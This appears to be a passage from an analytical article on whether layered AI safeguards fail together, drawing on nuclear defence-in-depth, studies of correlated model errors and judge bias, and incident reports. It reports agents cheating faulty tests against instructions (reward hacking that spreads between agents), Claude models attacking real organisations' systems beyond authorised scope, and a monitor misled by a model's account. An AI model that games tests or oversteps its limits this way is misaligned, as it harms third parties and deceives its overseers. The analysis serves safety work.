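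The table also shows a tension between the second and third premises. According to Dung and Mai, developers can readily combine RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and interpretability-based methods, such as representation engineering, in current training. But all four are vulnerable to early deception and dangerous generalisation. Debate and Scientist AI, which could withstand early deception, are harder to fit into the usual training process.

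Dung and Mai see an opportunity in combining debate with representation engineering. Debate withstands early deception, to which representation engineering is vulnerable. Representation engineering withstands capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment and hard evaluation, which could all defeat debate. But in each of these five conditions only one of the two techniques still works, so safety would depend on a single layer. Dung and Mai also acknowledge that whether debate works in practice is an open question.

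### How much the table can support

The entries are judgements, and the evidence for them varies. Dung and Mai mark RLHF as vulnerable to emergent misalignment because experiments have produced it in models trained with RLHF. They mark RLAIF the same way, but by analogy, because it is not publicly known whether the models in the original experiments were trained with AI feedback. For debate and capability jumps, they argue that humans might be unable to judge a debate between far more intelligent machines, just as gorillas could not reliably judge one between humans.

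How often two techniques fail together depends on how likely the condition is and how likely each technique is to fail under it, so it can't be determined from a correct "yes" in both rows alone. In the invented cases below, each technique fails only under a shared condition, and when that condition holds, the two fail independently. Each has an overall failure probability of 0.1.

| Probability of the condition | Probability that each technique fails under it | Probability that both fail |
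|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

All three cases would look the same in Dung and Mai's table, although the probability of joint failure ranges from 0.02 to 0.1, compared with 0.01 under full independence. The safety tax fits this scheme least well, because it is mainly a reason for developers not to use a technique, and an unused technique provides no layer.

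The text and the table also disagree in places. The table and the detailed analysis list dangerous generalisation as a weakness of representation engineering, but the discussion mentions only early deception when it compares the technique's weaknesses with those of debate. If the table is right, debate and representation engineering share a failure mode. The table rules out early deception and collusion for iterated amplification, while the text says that the systems may be prone to both. Iterated amplification would then have four failure modes instead of two, which would weaken the case for it. The text also treats capability jumps as a failure mode of Scientist AI, where the table has a question mark. The same table appeared in Dung and Mai's 2025 preprint, and the published version did not resolve these differences.

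Dung and Mai anticipate much of this criticism. They call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain", say that their lists are not exhaustive, and expect empirical work to revise the entries. They present it as a proof of concept for asking which failures safety techniques share. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it gives less support to their specific recommendations. The case for pairing debate with representation engineering depends partly on a disputed entry. The warning about RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training is better supported, because the disagreements do not affect those rows and the three techniques share the same basic training process.

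Dung and Mai also deliberately left out monitoring, adversarial testing and governance, which they consider promising additional layers because they work so differently. Most of the seven techniques belong to the first of the four layers that Bengio and colleagues distinguished in 2025: training, safeguards in the deployed product, monitoring after deployment, and society's ability to withstand harm. In nuclear terms, Dung and Mai mainly compared different pieces of equipment within one level. Their results are evidence about how diverse that level is, but not about whether a failure in training would also defeat the later filters and monitors.

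## Whether AI safeguards fail together, and where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Dung and Mai argued about which safety techniques share weaknesses, but had few measurements to draw on. Researchers have measured whether different language models make the same mistakes, which is a narrower question. This matters for safety because developers often use one model to check another, and a checker adds protection only if it is right in cases where the other model is wrong.

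### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two of the 349 models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, against 13% for random choices among the wrong answers. For the 71 models, the average was 60%, against 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

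Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend after correcting for the fact that accurate models agree a great deal by chance. Their score, in simplified form, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of zero means that two models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that scores rose with accuracy. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend, but they did not establish its cause.

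Kim and colleagues' percentages describe what happens once two models are both wrong, not how often that happens. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, counted joint errors directly. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli converted the average correlation between the models' errors, φ = 0.39, into an effective number of independent votes:

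n / (1 + (n − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

If the correlation stayed the same, adding more models could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

Layered safeguards, however, can block a request if any one filter objects, whereas a majority vote can overrule the one model that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If one correct model were enough to prevent an error, the error rate would fall from the best single model's 9.5% to 1.6%. This is the best case, since a system that stops whenever any of 15 models objects would also block many harmless requests.

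Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models from five families on true and false claims. If two models wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

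Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, joint errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The correlation matters more when errors are rare, as they must be in safeguards against catastrophic harm. Suppose that two checkers each miss one case in a hundred. If their errors were independent, both would miss one case in 10,000. With ρ = 0.36 both miss about 37, and with ρ = 0.26 about 27. The more diverse pair is better, but it still fails 27 times as often as the independence assumption predicts. (The example assumes that the correlation would stay the same at lower error rates.)

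Models can also share errors because they receive the same instructions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had been given. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between two different kinds of AI judge, and lists unstated conventions in the task as one possible cause. If several filters enforce the same written policy, they could all fail on cases the policy doesn't cover.

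### When one model checks another

Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%. Kim and colleagues found that judges inflate marks in this way because they accept wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

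These studies measure errors on test questions, which differ from safety failures. A model that gets a legal question wrong usually lacks knowledge, but a model that helps with a dangerous request may have all the knowledge it needs. A monitor's task can also be easier than that of the model it monitors, since recognising a dangerous answer may take less skill than writing one. The studies therefore cannot be used to estimate a beta factor for AI safeguards, but they do show that choosing a checking model from a different company is weak evidence of independence.

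### Cheating that spreads between agents

Correlated errors have a common cause, but failures can also propagate between AI agents that read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by writing code their instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated in this way, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

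An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in a record that other agents could read, and 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing it. The cheating spread through this shared record, which the reviewer did not control. Nuclear safety uses functional isolation to stop failures from spreading. Here, that would mean keeping rejected work out of the record.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents Vaid had planted stayed silent, the share of agents cheating grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When they posted warnings, it was 12% at the end.

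The spread had limits. No agent in the networks cheated on a second problem, and Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested in teams, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the network agents ran on one model, so they shared whatever made that model easy to influence. Cheating might spread less in a mixed network, but Vaid did not plant cheats in one. Vaid also mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than its rival. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one kind of task. The evidence from real use is less clear. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes bad behaviour that seems to have spread through a swarm of agents, but cautions that the affected agents had probably already been looking for ways to cheat.

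### One misconfiguration and two safeguards

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that Anthropic builds into its products. The remaining safeguards were the isolation of the test environment and the models' own restraint, and both failed.

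A nuclear engineer might suspect a common cause. The misconfiguration both broke the isolation and made the instructions false, which gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of an exercise. Anthropic does not interpret the incidents this way, although its first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), came close by treating them mainly as operational failures.

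By September Anthropic had changed its mind and identified two faults in the models themselves: they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they would risk harm to complete a task. To test what had driven the most serious incident, Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of it with altered evidence. Clues that the systems were real made the model much more likely to acknowledge that they might be, but hardly changed what it did. In another incident, the model recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds a case with no misconfiguration, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access and the model still took unauthorised actions.

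Some of Anthropic's evidence supports a common cause. When the researchers inserted a clear statement that a system was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated alternative. Accurate instructions might therefore have preserved some restraint. The misconfiguration probably contributed to both failures but does not fully explain the second.

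By WENRA's test, restraint failed as an independent level because it did not work when isolation was lost, the event it was needed for. In a simulated replica of the most serious incident, the model involved was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. If the simulation is a fair guide, restraint would have added little protection in the older model and more in the newer ones. Anthropic believes that working isolation would have prevented the incidents, but holds that "Claude should behave appropriately when other layers fail". It also found that one type of monitor would have missed the most serious incident because the monitor accepted the model's account of the situation.

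### An opponent that looks for gaps

Unlike a reactor, a capable attacker or a misaligned model may search the safeguards for weaknesses, and can make unrelated weaknesses coincide when they would almost never do so by chance. Suppose three independent safeguards fail together on one request in a million. Someone who can send a million varied requests has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through, even without learning anything from failed attempts. On this view, studying correlations is irrelevant, and one very strong safeguard is worth more than several that a skilled opponent can defeat with little extra effort.

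But shared weaknesses matter even more against an opponent, because finding one defeats several safeguards. If the weaknesses differ, the attacker must find several that work in the same attempt, and each failed attempt gives the defenders a chance to notice and respond. How much this helps depends on the attacker's skill. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) draws on experience with critical systems such as aircraft flight control, where engineers define "design basis threats", the attacks a system must withstand, much as nuclear designers define the largest flood a plant must withstand. Developers could likewise claim independence against a stated class of attacker, though the objection still applies to attackers far beyond that class.

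Gregoire reports in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* that nuclear security, which protects plants from intelligent opponents, has no guidance on providing independent levels, although nuclear safety has plenty. The layers of physical protection are not independent, because detecting or delaying an intruder achieves nothing unless somebody responds. Gregoire thinks that the five levels can and should be carried over to physical and computer security, and proposes objectives for each. Even so, people who cite INSAG-10 in support of AI safeguards are borrowing from nuclear safety, which plans for accidents rather than attackers.

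### Many safeguards, one model

Engineers can put two pumps in separate buildings, but many AI safeguards have no such separation because they act on the same model. Goel and colleagues give the example of unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Researchers had proposed it as a complement to training the model to refuse dangerous requests, but later work found that the two function similarly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) raises the same concern about software that AI models write, defend and test, since all three stages may miss the same defect.

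Some safeguards are outside the model, such as network isolation, limited permissions and human approval. Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards, which are simpler systems that check whether the main system stays within limits known to be safe. A guard can protect a reactor using a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, without a detailed picture of the core. Relying instead on adjustments to the AI model itself reminds them of "the fox guarding the henhouse".

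A simple guard needs a limit that is easy to measure, such as a cap on the speed of a robot's arm. No instrument measures whether advice is harmful, so developers tend to use another language model as the guard, which may bring back the correlated errors. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in guards that use such models and calls for measuring the failure risk they share with the system they monitor.

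Nuclear plants also have a pressure vessel that cannot be duplicated, so INSAG asks for convincing evidence that it is very reliable instead of asking for independent levels. The nuclear comparison still applies where every safeguard depends on one AI model, but the model then needs the same kind of evidence, which developers cannot yet provide. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that the available tests of such models, including deliberate attacks by testers, give very little confidence.

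### Few failure rates to multiply

INSAG's argument for several moderately reliable levels depends on failure rates that engineers can observe. AI developers have few such rates, and a new model or a new kind of attack can quickly make them obsolete. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that adding a second system of a different design improves reliability, but they find the improvement very hard to quantify because "you cannot simply assume that failures are independent". The second system probably makes the whole much safer but does less to increase the confidence that anyone can justify. A developer may therefore be right to add a safeguard and still have no basis for claiming that the risk is one in a million.

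Nuclear engineers also have poor data on common-cause failures and rely partly on judgement. But AI developers can run several software safeguards together on millions of cases and count the joint failures, which is impractical in a reactor. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further incidents and found none as severe as the four it already knew of.

Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. This gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

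Joint tests can reveal failures only in situations that somebody thought to test. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a test in which a cybersecurity exercise gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its permitted scope.

### Naming what two safeguards share

Developers can use the independence principle as a test even without failure rates. For each pair of safeguards, they can list the training data, model, staff, infrastructure and assumptions that both depend on. Ten safeguards form only 45 pairs, and checking them will also reveal any cause that threatens three or more safeguards. The table applies the test to Anthropic's incidents and to an invented example.

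| Possible shared dependency | Isolation and restraint in Anthropic's tests | A model and a filter built from the same base model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | None, since isolation involves no training | Most of it |
| Model | None | The base model |
| Staff | The partner that built the tests | Perhaps the authors of the policy that both follow |
| Infrastructure | The test environment | Perhaps the same servers |
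| Assumptions | That the model could not reach the internet | That the policy covers every dangerous request |

Isolation and restraint look well separated in the first two rows, and a review limited to training data and models would have passed them, even though both relied on the same false assumption.

One missed dependency between safeguards can raise the risk of failure more than many added safeguards lower it. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed safety framework for generative AI, includes a proof that adding layers cannot guarantee a probability of joint failure below that of the common cause, which is the same limit the beta factor implies.

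Once developers find a dependency between two safeguards, they can try to remove it, for instance by building the filter from a different base model. They should then test whether the safeguards share fewer errors. If they cannot remove the dependency, they should count the two safeguards as one against the failures it causes.
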